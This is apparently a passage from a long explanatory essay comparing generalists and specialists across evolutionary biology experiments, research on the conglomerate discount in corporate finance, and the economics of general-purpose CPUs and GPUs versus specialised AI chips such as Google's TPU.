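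Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026), in *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, got different results with two viruses that infect the same bacterium. They grew each virus for 15 rounds at 37°C, at 42°C or with the temperature alternating between rounds, using six populations per treatment. One virus, φLUZ19, already grew well at both temperatures. Its populations grown at alternating temperatures matched the 37°C specialists at 37°C and the 42°C specialists at 42°C, despite spending only eight rounds at 37°C and seven at 42°C.

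The other virus, φ14-1, had grown very poorly at 42°C before the experiment. After four hours at that temperature, its alternating populations had produced about 400 times as many viruses as populations that had evolved at 37°C, but only about a three-hundredth as many as the 42°C specialists. This could be a tradeoff, but the specialists had spent 15 rounds at 42°C and the alternating populations only seven. The populations also showed no difference at 37°C, though the team thinks the viruses may have reached their maximum numbers before that measurement, which would have hidden any difference. Giving the alternating populations 30 rounds would help show whether they lagged the specialists because of a tradeoff or because they had less time at 42°C.

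When Greenrod and colleagues grew the two viruses together at alternating temperatures, φ14-1 adapted faster and φLUZ19 adapted less than they had alone. A competitor can therefore determine whether a population becomes a good generalist.

Compromise can also occur within a single gene. *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF*, a July 2026 study of *Salmonella*, started with bacteria that lacked a gene they needed to grow once a nutrient ran out. In separate populations, mutations in two other genes restored growth. The study argues that alternating between plenty and scarcity can favour versions of a gene that do two jobs, even if they do neither as well as possible. More time to evolve may not remove this trade-off, but an extra copy of the gene could ease it, as in the insects that eat milkweed.

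### How specialists can win without a tradeoff

Michael Whitlock argued in 1996 that specialists could outcompete generalists even if breadth never harmed performance directly, because specialists adapt faster. Selection can improve an ability only when organisms use it. Suppose a mutation increases growth on one food by 1%. In a specialist that always eats this food, the mutation gives a 1% advantage in every generation. In a generalist that eats it a tenth of the time, the average advantage is 0.1%, so the mutation takes roughly ten times as long to spread and is more likely to disappear by chance. Selection in the generalist is also slower to remove harmful mutations that affect only growth on that food.

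Slower adaptation would make little difference if conditions stayed the same, because the generalist would eventually catch up with the specialist. It matters more when conditions keep changing. A parasite must keep adapting to its host's defences, and a plant-eating insect to new poisons. A generalist that adapts slowly to each of its hosts may always lag behind a specialist that adapts to only one.

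Lisa Bono and colleagues developed this idea in a 2020 review, arguing that the drawback of breadth may be a reduced ability to adapt later, which a measurement of present growth would miss. They gave two possible reasons, weaker selection in each environment and the order in which mutations arise. A population that expands its niche may first acquire mutations that avoid or repair a conflict between environments, and these may prevent it from reaching better solutions later. In the yeasts studied by Fasanello and colleagues, however, alternating between environments seems to have helped a few lineages reach better solutions.

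Generalists adapt slowly because they divide their time under selection among several environments. If a generalist had as much time in each environment as that environment's specialist, this particular disadvantage would disappear. In nature, however, a species does not get extra time for having a broader diet. A large population helps a generalist adapt because it produces more useful mutations and loses fewer of them by chance.

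### Variation over time favours generalists

When conditions change from year to year, a generalist can win even if specialists have the higher peak. Suppose a specialist doubles its numbers in a good year and halves them in a bad one, while a generalist multiplies by 1.2 in both. The specialist has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.25 against 1.2. But as in the earlier example of wet and dry years, the geometric mean determines long-run growth:

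specialist: √(2.0 × 0.5) = 1.0  
generalist: √(1.2 × 1.2) = 1.2

After ten good years and ten bad ones, the specialist population is the same size as when it started, while the generalist population is about 38 times as large. The generalist grew less than the specialist in good years but grew more overall because it avoided the specialist's losses in bad years.

Now suppose good and bad conditions exist side by side. In every generation, half of each type's young land in good patches and half in bad ones, and the survivors mix before breeding. The specialist now multiplies by 1.25 per generation, because its successes and failures add up within each one. It beats the generalist, although neither type's abilities have changed. If the young can find or stay in good patches, the specialist does better still.

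The size of the patches and how far offspring travel determine which average applies. In *Dealing with stochastic environmental variation in space and time*, Crowley, Ehlman and colleagues (2015) combine both kinds of variation in one model. They compare specialists and generalists with bet-hedging parents, which spread their risk by producing more than one type of offspring. A mixed brood can protect a family from a bad year even if none of its members is a generalist.

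Experiments with animals and their parasites partly fit the distinction between variation over time and variation between places. In *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (2014), fruit flies evolved at temperatures that were constant, varied between places or changed over time. Flies from the last group laid more eggs at every temperature than flies from the other groups. Variation between places did not produce generalists, although the researchers had expected it to, and constant temperatures did not produce specialists.

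*Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite* found that parasites became specialists when they infected a uniform, unchanging host population, and generalists when the hosts were diverse or changed over time. The specialists were worse at infecting other hosts, which is consistent with a cost of adaptation. Once an infection had succeeded, however, specialists did not produce more spores in their usual host than in others.

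Tradeoffs may also arise more readily in spatially varied environments than in a flask of glucose. Leiby and Marx note that bacteria have split into specialists within tens or hundreds of generations when their environment had several habitats, several foods at once or a food in short supply. In those settings selection favors different abilities at the same time, and antagonistic pleiotropy seems to be the main cause of the tradeoffs. The slow losses in Lenski's lines may therefore be typical of simple environments rather than of microbes in general.

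### How fast conditions change

The geometric mean determines which type wins only if both survive through a whole cycle. If the specialist in the example had 20 good years in a row, it would outgrow the generalist by a factor of about 27,000. In a habitat with room for 10,000 individuals, the generalist would probably die out before the first bad year. Selection therefore favours whichever type suits present conditions when change is very slow, and the type with the best long-run average when change is fast relative to the time selection needs.

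In *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, McEnany and Good (2026) studied what happens between these extremes. Earlier theory usually considered one mutation at a time. In a large population of microbes, many useful mutations arise at once, and a lineage survives only if it keeps gaining new ones. A mutation that helps in current conditions makes its lineage grow quickly, and a larger lineage gains its next useful mutation sooner. This head start can last even after conditions change and the original mutation becomes harmful.

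In their simulations, a mutation that helped much more in one environment than in the other could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as one with the same geometric mean and an equal effect in both. For rare mutations of this kind in a regular cycle, they derive an approximate ratio between the two probabilities:

e^(*dT*/2) / (*dT*),

where *d* is how far the mutation's effect on growth rises above its average in the good environment (and falls below it in the bad one), and *T* is the number of generations spent in each environment. With *d* = 0.05 and *T* = 200, *dT* is 10 and the ratio is about 15. The formula applies when *dT* is large and conditions change many times before any mutation takes over. Irregular cycles increase the advantage.

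Selection can then favour a mutation that gives the population slower long-run growth than another available mutation would. A population may therefore keep adapting to the current environment even where a generalist would do better over the whole cycle. McEnany and Good assume only two environments and mutations whose effects do not depend on one another. They propose testing the prediction with barcoded lineages, which would reveal useful mutations while they are still rare.

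### Do specialists decline faster in disturbed habitats?

If variability favours generalists, disturbance in the wild should harm specialists more. An organism that lives in few conditions can lose its whole habitat at once, however well it performs there. The evidence from microbes in a Chinese river that receives distillery wastewater is mixed.

*Distribution patterns and community assembly processes of generalists and specialists* (2026) estimated how often generalist and specialist microbes formed new species and went extinct in different parts of the river. Below the outlet, estimated extinction rates were higher for specialists and lower for generalists than upstream. But specialists had the higher extinction rate of the two groups in only one stretch below the outlet, while generalists had the higher rate in the other stretches and upstream. Below the outlet, specialists also formed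 new species faster, and their estimated diversification rate rose.

These rates are a poor substitute for counting populations before and after a disturbance. New species normally take far longer to form than a river takes to respond to wastewater, and stretches of one river may differ in many ways besides pollution. A faster decline of specialists also would not show that they perform better in their own niche, because specializing is risky in a changing habitat whether or not it raises peak performance.

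## Diversified companies and the conglomerate discount

Companies can change their breadth much faster than microbes can. A paint manufacturer can become a generalist within months by buying a toymaker. Economists call a firm that operates in several industries a diversified firm or a conglomerate. Such firms account for more than half of US production, according to the survey *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2006).

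In the 1990s economists found that US investors valued diversified firms at less than a matching set of single-industry firms. They called the gap the diversification discount, or conglomerate discount, and many took it as evidence that breadth makes firms perform worse. Others have since questioned what causes the discount and whether it exists.

### How economists measure the discount

The ideal test for a conglomerate discount would compare a firm's market value with the total market value of its divisions. But divisions have no share price of their own, so economists estimate each division's value from the values of firms that operate only in its industry. For a company that makes paint and toys, they would use firms that make only paint and firms that make only toys.

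| Division | Sales | Value of a typical single-industry firm per dollar of sales | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | $300 million | $1.00 | $300 million |
| Toys | $200 million | $1.50 | $300 million |
| Total | $500 million | | $600 million |

If the company's shares and debt are together worth $516 million, it trades at 14% less than the $600 million sum of its parts. Many economists instead report the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two values, ln(516/600) = −0.15. They can also value the divisions by assets or earnings rather than sales.

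A company that makes both paint and toys has the combined budget of a paint firm and a toymaker, so a real discount would have to come from the divisions interfering with each other or from the cost of managing them together.

### The findings of the 1990s

Larry Lang and René Stulz published one of the two founding studies in 1994. They compared US firms in each year from 1978 to 1990 using Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Firms with two divisions had a lower q than comparable single-industry firms, and much of the gap remained after they accounted for differences in size and access to finance. However, they found little evidence that divisions beyond the second lowered value further. If breadth itself were the problem, a firm in five industries should do worse than a firm in two.

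*Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (Berger and Ofek, 1995), the other founding study, estimated the average loss at 13% to 15% of a firm's value between 1986 and 1991. The loss was smaller when the divisions belonged to the same broad industry.

The total loss across US firms in 1995 was more than $800 billion by this method, according to *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, a paper Graham, Lemmon and Wolf first circulated in 1998. If the estimate were right, shareholders could gain a great deal by breaking up conglomerates. Robert Comment and Gregg Jarrell found that share prices did tend to rise from 1978 to 1989 when firms sold divisions and concentrated on fewer industries.

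### Competition for capital inside the firm

The usual explanation for the conglomerate discount is how a conglomerate divides money among its divisions. A single-industry firm that wants to build a factory must use its own profits or persuade outside investors to pay for it. In a conglomerate, the head office can also take profits from one division and invest them in another. Economists call this an internal capital market.

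In principle, diversification should be an advantage. In a 1997 model by Jeremy Stein, managers enjoy running bigger and better projects, so they exaggerate the projects' prospects. Outside investors know this and lend less than the managers ask for, which leaves some good projects short of money. A head office can inspect the projects itself and move money from the worst to the best.

The head office's attention is limited, though, and in the model it monitors each project less well as the number of projects grows. To divide a fixed sum, it only has to rank the projects, but breadth can make ranking harder. If the head office is too optimistic about the whole toy industry, it will overrate every toy project but may still rank them correctly against each other. If it has to compare toys with paint, the same mistake leads it to give the toy division too much money.

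Other economists think internal politics makes the problem worse. Managers bargain for their divisions, and a head office may support a weak one out of fairness or to save a business it should close. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (1998), in *The cost of diversity*, modelled a head office with limited power over its divisions. In the model, money flowed towards the least efficient divisions, and the distortion grew as the divisions' investment opportunities diverged. They tested the model on diversified US firms from 1979 to 1993 and found that these firms did misallocate investment.

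Berger and Ofek reported two patterns that fit this explanation. Diversified firms that invested heavily in industries with poor prospects had lower values. A division with negative cash flow also lowered a diversified firm's value, while negative cash flow had no detectable effect on the value of a single-industry firm. One interpretation is that conglomerates use money from successful businesses to support failing ones.

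Using census data, Maksimovic and Phillips found in earlier work that conglomerates' plants spend less on new buildings and equipment than those of single-industry firms, and that most conglomerates grow as profit-maximising firms would be expected to. These results make it harder to blame the average discount on overinvestment, though some conglomerates may still waste capital.

### Were these firms already worth less?

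A firm has more reason to enter a new industry when its own is shrinking. If it diversifies, its value may be low because of the shrinking industry rather than the diversification. Campa and Kedia (2002) argued in *Explaining the Diversification Discount* that earlier comparisons had confused these two causes.

Campa and Kedia used US company data from 1978 to 1996 and tried three ways to separate the effect of diversifying from other differences between firms. The first compared each firm with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between firms. The second used factors that influence the decision to diversify but should not otherwise affect a firm's value, such as how common diversification was in its industry. The third estimated a correction for hidden traits that make firms more likely to diversify. The discount shrank with all three methods,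 and in some estimates it became a premium.

These corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. For example, diversification may be common in an industry because the industry is in trouble, in which case how common it is can't cleanly separate the two causes. Villalonga (2004) instead examined 167 cases in which a single-industry firm diversified, compared them with similar firms that did not, and found no significant effect on value.

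In a 2000 draft, Graham and colleagues studied 286 acquisitions of one US company by another between 1980 and 1995. Both companies were listed, so the researchers could observe their market values before the purchase. Over the two years around the acquisition, the buyer's value fell by about 6% relative to its benchmark. But the acquired firms were already trading about 9% below their benchmarks in their last year of independence.

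The paper shows why this matters with a numerical example. A firm with sales of 100 is worth 115, which is typical of its industry. It buys a firm in a second industry, with sales of 65, at the market price of 70. A typical firm of that size in the second industry would be worth 81. The merged firm is worth 185 and its benchmark is 196, so it appears to have a discount of about 6%. The merger has not destroyed any value, because the two firms were together worth 185 before it.

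In a second sample, single-industry firms that added divisions went from no discount to a 13% discount, and the low value of the businesses they acquired explained about half of it. Firms that had only changed how they reported their divisions, or had grown into new industries without acquiring other companies, had no discount. Graham and colleagues accept that inefficiency could explain the rest of the 13% discount.

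Owen Lamont and Christopher Polk answered the argument about self-selection by studying changes that firms had not chosen. In *Does diversification destroy value?* (2002), they measured a firm's diversity by how much its industries differed in their rates of investment. If investment booms in toys and stalls in paint, a company that makes both becomes more diverse without deciding to. Among 1,987 diversified firms from 1980 to 1997, such outside changes accounted for 80% of the variation in diversity, and firms lost value when their industries' investment rates diverged.

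This is the best evidence that conglomerates themselves cause some of the loss, and it fits the idea that money is harder to divide among unlike divisions. Villalonga objected that the measure captures how much a firm's industries differ, not how many it has, and found the two uncorrelated. If both sides are right, the number of industries may matter less than how much they differ.

Research on banks also supports the original view. In *Is There a Diversification Discount in Financial Conglomerates?*, Laeven and Levine found that investors placed a lower value on firms that combined lending with other financial services than on a set of specialised firms. They could not identify a single cause, but thought the result was consistent with managers pursuing their own interests at shareholders' expense.

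### The choice of data and benchmark

All of this assumes that economists can tell which firms are diversified. The early studies relied on the divisions that companies listed in their annual reports. US rules required a company to report a division separately only if it made up at least 10% of the company's sales, assets or profits. Managers also had considerable freedom to decide what counted as one division.

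*Diversification Discount or Premium?* (Villalonga, 2004) used census records of every US workplace instead of these company reports. The sample contained 12,708 firm-years (each is one firm observed in one year) from 1989 to 1996. Companies reported an average of 1.7 divisions but operated in an average of 7.9 industries, and one operated in 133. The share of the sample that appeared diversified was 36% in company reports and 79% in census records.

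With the company reports, diversified firms had a q that was 0.18 lower than that of single-industry firms, relative to their benchmarks. With the census records, the q of diversified firms in the same sample was 0.28 higher than that of single-industry firms. Both differences are large compared with the average q of 1.8.

Villalonga offers two explanations. The first is that companies tend to group related businesses into one division, so their reports mainly show diversification into unrelated industries. Investors may dislike unrelated diversification and reward the related kind. The second is that companies may group their businesses to hide the most profitable ones from competitors, which would make the reported divisions look worse than they are.

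The estimated premium also has weaknesses. Few firms in the census sample operated in only one industry, so most of the benchmarks came from broad industry groups. The premium fell to 0.18 after Villalonga removed the firms with the crudest benchmarks, and it was close to zero among purely manufacturing firms. The single-industry firms were also much smaller, averaging 326 employees against 9,726 for the diversified firms. Maksimovic and Phillips suggest that the diversified firms may look good only in comparison with small, unproductive rivals.

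The difference in size can also bias the result the other way, as Hund, Monk and Tice (2024) argue in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, which covers 102,497 firm-years from 1977 to 2016. The usual method gave a discount of about 11%, but the average diversified firm had about 15 times the sales of its benchmark and was 3.5 times as old. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large, old firms, probably because they expect slower growth.

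For example, firms with sales of $400 million were worth about $1.60 per dollar of sales, and firms with sales of $200 million about $1.78. Even a perfectly managed company with $400 million in sales and two equal divisions would therefore have a discount of about 10% if economists compared it with two typical $200 million firms.

Hund and colleagues tested this with a placebo. They first compared each diversified firm with single-industry firms the size of its divisions, and found a discount of 15.2%. Then they replaced each diversified firm with a single-industry firm of the same total size and repeated the calculation. They still found a discount of 10.6%, although the replacements were not diversified. Among firms with sales above $250 million, the two discounts did not differ significantly.

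Among firms of similar size and age, diversified firms had a small premium, which became statistically insignificant after accounting for other differences such as profitability. This comparison ignored industry, so it could match an airline parts maker with a chain of shops, but the discount did not reappear when broad or narrow industry groups were added. The share prices of diversified firms also moved more closely with those of firms of similar size and age than with those of the usual benchmarks.

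Hund and colleagues repeated Villalonga's comparison of firms that diversified with similar firms that did not, using a much larger sample, and the discount hardly changed. Self-selection may explain less of the discount than Campa and Kedia thought, and the difference in size and age may explain more. On present evidence, the average US conglomerate probably loses little or no value from being diversified, although firms with very different divisions may be an exception.

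### When internal capital is worth most

An internal capital market should be most useful when outside investors are unwilling or unable to lend. Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu argued in 1997 that this is normal in many developing economies, where companies' accounts may be unreliable, courts may be slow and experienced managers may be scarce. A large business group such as India's Tata can raise money, train managers and lend its reputation to a new venture. In a 2000 study of Indian groups, they found that performance first fell as groups became more diversified, then rose beyond a certain level. Companies in the most diversified groups outperformed independent ones.

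Financial crises create similar conditions in rich countries. Kuppuswamy and Villalonga (2016), in *Does Diversification Create Value in the Presence of External Financing Constraints?*, found that the value of diversification rose during the 2007–2009 crisis. Conglomerates could borrow more than comparable single-industry firms, partly because a firm with several sources of income is less likely to lose them all at once, which makes lending to it less risky.

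Hund and colleagues' longer record agrees with this if one uses their benchmark. Diversification was worth most at the height of the 2007–2009 recession and least during the technology boom of the late 1990s, when even young companies with doubtful prospects could raise money easily. The traditional measure peaked during that boom, which is hard to explain if the measure captures the value of internal capital. Breadth can help firms, as it can help organisms in variable conditions, by protecting them in bad years rather than by improving their performance in good ones.

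### Are the divisions worse at their work?

The discount measures what investors will pay for a firm, which depends on its management as well as the quality of its products. A conglomerate could make the best jet engines in the world and still trade at a discount because its head office spent the profits on a failing television network. Its jet engineers work only on engines, so the firm is broad although most of its employees are specialists. The divisions mainly share capital and the attention of senior managers. How efficiently they can do this depends on how well managers know and trust one another, which might be different in a firm made of copies of one AI.

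A discount can appear even when diversification makes shareholders richer. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and is worth $150 million, so its q is 1.5. It then spends $100 million on a business worth $120 million in a new industry. Its shareholders gain $20 million, but its q falls to 270/200, or 1.35. A firm that has run out of excellent projects in its own industry and moves on to good ones elsewhere would therefore appear to be destroying value. Gomes and Livdan's model, in which firms diversify based on their size and productivity, reproduces the discount.

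Productivity is closer than market value to performance at a task, because it measures how much a plant produces from its labour, equipment and materials. In *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, Schoar (2002) used the US census of manufacturing plants and found that, at any given time, conglomerates were more productive than single-industry firms. If they also had lower market values, someone other than the shareholders must have received the benefit. Schoar found some evidence that it went to employees as higher wages.

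Diversified firms were more productive than narrow ones, even though a firm's overall productivity fell somewhat when it diversified. The plants it acquired improved, but the plants it already owned got worse by enough to outweigh the gain. A likely reason is that senior managers turned their attention to the new business and neglected the old one. This would be a true cost of breadth, since managers have limited attention to divide among businesses, and it resembles the hidden tradeoff that may exist among yeasts.

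More recent work is more favourable to diversification. Bet (2024), in *The Productivity Effects Of Corporate Diversification*, used a model of US manufacturers to estimate how diversifying affects later productivity. The average effect was positive but varied considerably between industries and production units. Neither study covers services, and fewer than a fifth of diversified US firms operate only in manufacturing. Both studies also measure typical plants rather than the best ones, so they do not show whether the leading firm in an industry is more likely to be a specialist.

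### Which organisations survive

Sociologists have studied the question by looking at firms' survival instead of their value. In 1977 Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied Levins's fitness sets to organisations. They reasoned that a generalist must maintain staff and equipment it does not currently need, so a specialist should do better in stable conditions. A specialist can also wait out a short slump but is more likely to fail in a long one, so changing conditions do not always favour the generalist. Hannan and Freeman later found broadly this pattern in restaurant failures in 18 Californian cities.

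Glenn Carroll's 1985 theory of resource partitioning explains how large generalists can help small specialists survive. Newspapers that aim at a whole city compete for the same readers, and the biggest can spread the cost of reporting and printing over the most copies. As the smaller general papers close, the survivors concentrate on the middle of the market and leave readers with unusual interests with fewer papers that suit them. This makes room for papers aimed at one neighbourhood, language or profession. Carroll found that specialist newspapers were less likely to fail in cities where a few large papers dominated.

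Carroll and Anand Swaminathan later used the same theory to explain why small breweries multiplied in the United States after a few large companies had taken over the beer market. Many drinkers wanted beer from a small, traditional producer and distrusted similar beer from a large one. In such cases, a specialist can keep its customers even if a generalist could match its product. A neighbourhood newspaper may also survive because the city's main paper earns more by sending its reporters elsewhere, even if those reporters would cover the neighbourhood better.

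## General-purpose and special-purpose computer chips

Engineers can measure how much performance a chip loses by being general-purpose much more directly than researchers can measure the equivalent loss in a company. A chip's circuits share silicon and electricity, which are easier to measure than each division's share of a company's money and managers.

The central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, is a generalist that can run any program. Fixed-function circuits are the most specialized and do only one job, such as compressing video. Graphics processing units (GPUs) fall in between. A typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations at once, so it is faster on jobs that split into many similar parts and slower on the rest.

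### Where a general processor's energy goes

A CPU works through a list of instructions. For each one, it fetches the instruction from memory, decodes it to determine which circuits to use, loads the numbers, performs the operation and stores the result. Of these steps, only the operation advances the task. In a fixed circuit, wires carry each number straight to the unit that uses it next, so there are no instructions to fetch or decode.

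In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) measured how this overhead affects energy use in high-definition video compression. An Intel Pentium 4 running highly optimised software used about 2,000 millijoules per frame, while a fixed circuit used 4. A simpler system of four general processors also used about 500 times as much energy as the fixed circuit. The researchers customised this simpler system in steps to see what would close the gap.

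Each instruction used about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the simple arithmetic operations in video compression require well under one picojoule each. Eliminating instruction fetching and decoding would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even eliminating everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it only 20-fold, because those units also used far more energy than such small operations require.

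| Design | Energy per frame, relative to the fixed circuit |
|---|---|
| Four general processors | 500 |
| With units that apply one instruction to many numbers | 50 |
| With units built for each stage of video compression | 3 |
| Fixed circuit | 1 |

The units in the second row are useful for many programs, and modern CPUs have similar ones. They let one instruction act on up to 18 numbers, but about 90% of the energy still went to overhead. The custom units in the third row did hundreds of operations per instruction; one compared 256 pairs of pixels in a single step. With these units, the system matched the fixed circuit's speed in a similar area of silicon.

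The customised processor could still run other programs, so it was a generalist that came close to a specialist's peak performance. Hameed and colleagues acknowledge that some people might call this building a fixed circuit inside a processor. The design resembles the exception Goldfeder and colleagues allow for a general AI with a protein module inside it. It needed two or three special units for each stage of compression, which take up silicon and are little use for anything else. Smartphone makers accept this drawback, and much of the circuitry on a phone's main chip is specialised.

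Video compression is an extreme case of the gains from customisation because each calculation uses so little energy. Calculations with decimals take about ten times as much energy, so the overhead of a general-purpose chip matters less. Programs that spend most of their energy reading memory also gain little from custom arithmetic. Even within video compression, the final stage consists largely of decisions that depend on one another, and customisation reduced its energy use only eightfold.

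### Google's first TPU

The most important special-purpose chips today are those for neural networks, whose computation consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Google's engineers had considered such chips since 2006 but decided that the few applications that would benefit could run on spare computers at no extra cost. They changed their minds in 2013, when they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition.

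The result was the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which took 15 months to design, build and install, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). It has a grid of 65,536 multipliers. Reading from memory takes a lot of energy, so numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, and each read serves many multiplications. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip. The TPU also saves energy by using 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough to run a trained network. Training at that time needed decimals, so Google bought GPUs for it.

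On six applications that represented 95% of its workload, Google's TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel CPU and Nvidia GPU that the company was using at the time, and its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times as high. The specialized chip was also at most half the size of the CPU and used less power.

The TPU's lead varied widely by application. One image network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, while a network for processing sequences ran only 1.2 times as fast, which was no improvement on the GPU. The TPU could multiply numbers faster than its memory could supply them, which held back four of the six applications. The performance-per-watt figures also exclude the power used by each chip's host server. With that power included, the TPU's performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the GPU's.

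The engineers were evaluating their own company's chip, and they had turned off the GPU's fastest mode because fewer GPUs would have fit in each server with it on. Part of the TPU's lead also came from a response deadline. In one application with a 7-millisecond limit, the CPU and GPU reached only about 40% of their maximum output, compared with 80% for the TPU. The TPU leaves out CPU and GPU features that speed up the average response but make the slowest responses harder to predict.

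### Why general chips won for decades

Specialised chips did not take over despite these large gaps. In the first version of their paper, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) wrote that the main reason was that general processors sell in such high volumes that they are much cheaper for what they do.

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, who study the economics of computing, described in 2021 how this advantage reinforced itself. Sales of CPUs paid for research and factories, which led to better CPUs that attracted more buyers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in a decade. By contrast, the maker of a specialised chip had a much smaller market from which to recover its fixed cost, which was about $80 million for the most advanced technology in 2018.

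A specialised chip's lead also didn't last. If it starts out *h* times as fast as a general chip of the same price, and general chips improve by a fraction *r* each year, they catch up after

ln *h* / ln(1 + *r*) years.

According to Thompson and Spanuth's figures, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year up to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. CPUs improving at the earlier rate would take about 6 years (ln 10 / ln 1.48) to catch up with a specialised chip that started with a tenfold lead, compared with about 30 years at the later rate. This assumes that the specialised chip never changes. Its maker can use new manufacturing technology to stay ahead, but must then pay for another design.

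Thompson and Spanuth estimated how many specialised chips someone would need to build for the investment to pay off. The table lists their estimates next to the durations given by the formula.

| Initial lead | Years it lasts at 48% | Years it lasts at 8% | Chips needed at 48% | Chips needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 9 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 5.9 | 30 | 167,000 | 27,000 |
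| 100 times | 12 | 60 | 83,000 | 15,000 |

Lisp machines are a well-known example of specialised computers that lost out to general-purpose ones. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, but it ran slowly on ordinary computers, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed computers with hardware support for it. These machines could run any kind of program, but they were specialised for one language. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox sold them.

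The makers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. Companies such as Sun sold ordinary workstations to engineers of every kind, and their processors improved quickly. Lucid sold Lisp software for these cheaper machines. Customers could then get much of what a Lisp machine offered without buying one, and Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. The thresholds in the table don't apply directly, because chips cost far less to design in the 1980s than in 2018, but sales of 7,000 machines could not fund as much progress as sales across the whole workstation market.

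The two meanings of an equal budget give opposite results for computer chips. Given the same silicon and energy, a CPU performs worse than a fixed circuit at the task the circuit was designed for. But users of every kind of program funded CPU research, and for decades that funding was enough to overcome the disadvantage.

### How the economics turned

This advantage depended on rapid improvement, which ended. Until about 2004, smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. After that they could not, and shrinking them further also became more expensive. On a standard benchmark, CPU speed rose 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018.

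Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle then reversed. When new CPUs are only slightly better, people replace their computers less often, which leaves less money for improving the next generation. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years, up from every four. Slower progress also lowers the number of chips needed to justify a specialised design. For a design that is only twice as fast, the number falls by a factor of 12, as the table shows. Each user who switches to specialised chips further reduces the money available to improve CPUs.

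They expected the benefits to be uneven. Databases gain little from special hardware because their calculations are poorly suited to it. A scientist with an unusual calculation may need too few chips to justify the cost of designing one, and thousands of small users with the same need may be unable to pool their demand. Cloud companies can help by paying for a chip and renting it out.

### AI chips in 2026

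Most AI computing now runs on specialised chips. Nvidia's GPUs descend from graphics chips, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, classes the current ones as specialised AI chips in *What you need to know about AI chips*, alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The competition is therefore between GPUs, which companies of all kinds buy for many uses, and custom chips that large cloud companies design mainly for their own AI work.

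Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing power that each chipmaker shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate at which an Nvidia H100 GPU performs 8-bit operations.

| Maker | Type of chip | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPU | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | Custom (TPU) | 976,000 | 22% |
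| AMD | GPU | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | Custom (Trainium) | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | AI chip (Ascend) | 132,000 | 3% |

GPUs thus supplied about 70% of the new computing power, and Google's and Amazon's custom chips about 27%. The custom share appears to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites projections that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about 60%.

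Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is about 30 times the 27,000 chips that Thompson and Spanuth thought would justify a design with a tenfold lead. Design costs have risen since 2018, but probably not by enough to make 800,000 chips too few. According to Epoch AI, five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A single buyer can therefore be large enough to pay for its own chip.

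The designers of a custom AI chip such as a TPU can leave out whatever neural networks don't need, but the chip then has few other uses. A GPU can also run physics simulations and draw graphics, and it works with software that most AI developers already know. If AI demand fell, Nvidia could sell GPUs to other customers.

Giving up generality seems to bring a much smaller gain in performance than it did in 2015. In September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive said that the newest TPU for running models performs at least comparably to Nvidia's latest GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first TPU was about 15 times as fast as its GPU rival, so this is a modest claim, especially from someone with an interest in praising the chip. One reason for the smaller gain is that GPUs became more specialised. In 2017 Nvidia began adding units for matrix multiplication, the core calculation of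 neural networks, much as Hameed and colleagues had added video units to a general processor.

TPUs became broader when later versions could train networks as well as run them, but they are now becoming more specialized again. In *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, Martin (2026) reports that the eighth generation is the first to come in different configurations for different work, such as large-scale training and real-time reasoning.

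Price may matter more than speed. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. If so, part of the TPU's appeal comes from Nvidia's high margin rather than the design of either chip. Comparisons of computing power are also approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper, and chips with the same peak rate can differ in memory and software.

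### General models make specialised chips pay

Google could justify the TPU because neural networks had become useful for many tasks. Jouppi and colleagues point out that the same chip could handle speech, vision, translation and search ranking, and it also ran AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. If each task had needed its own kind of calculation, Google would have had to design several chips, and some of them might not have had enough users to justify their cost.

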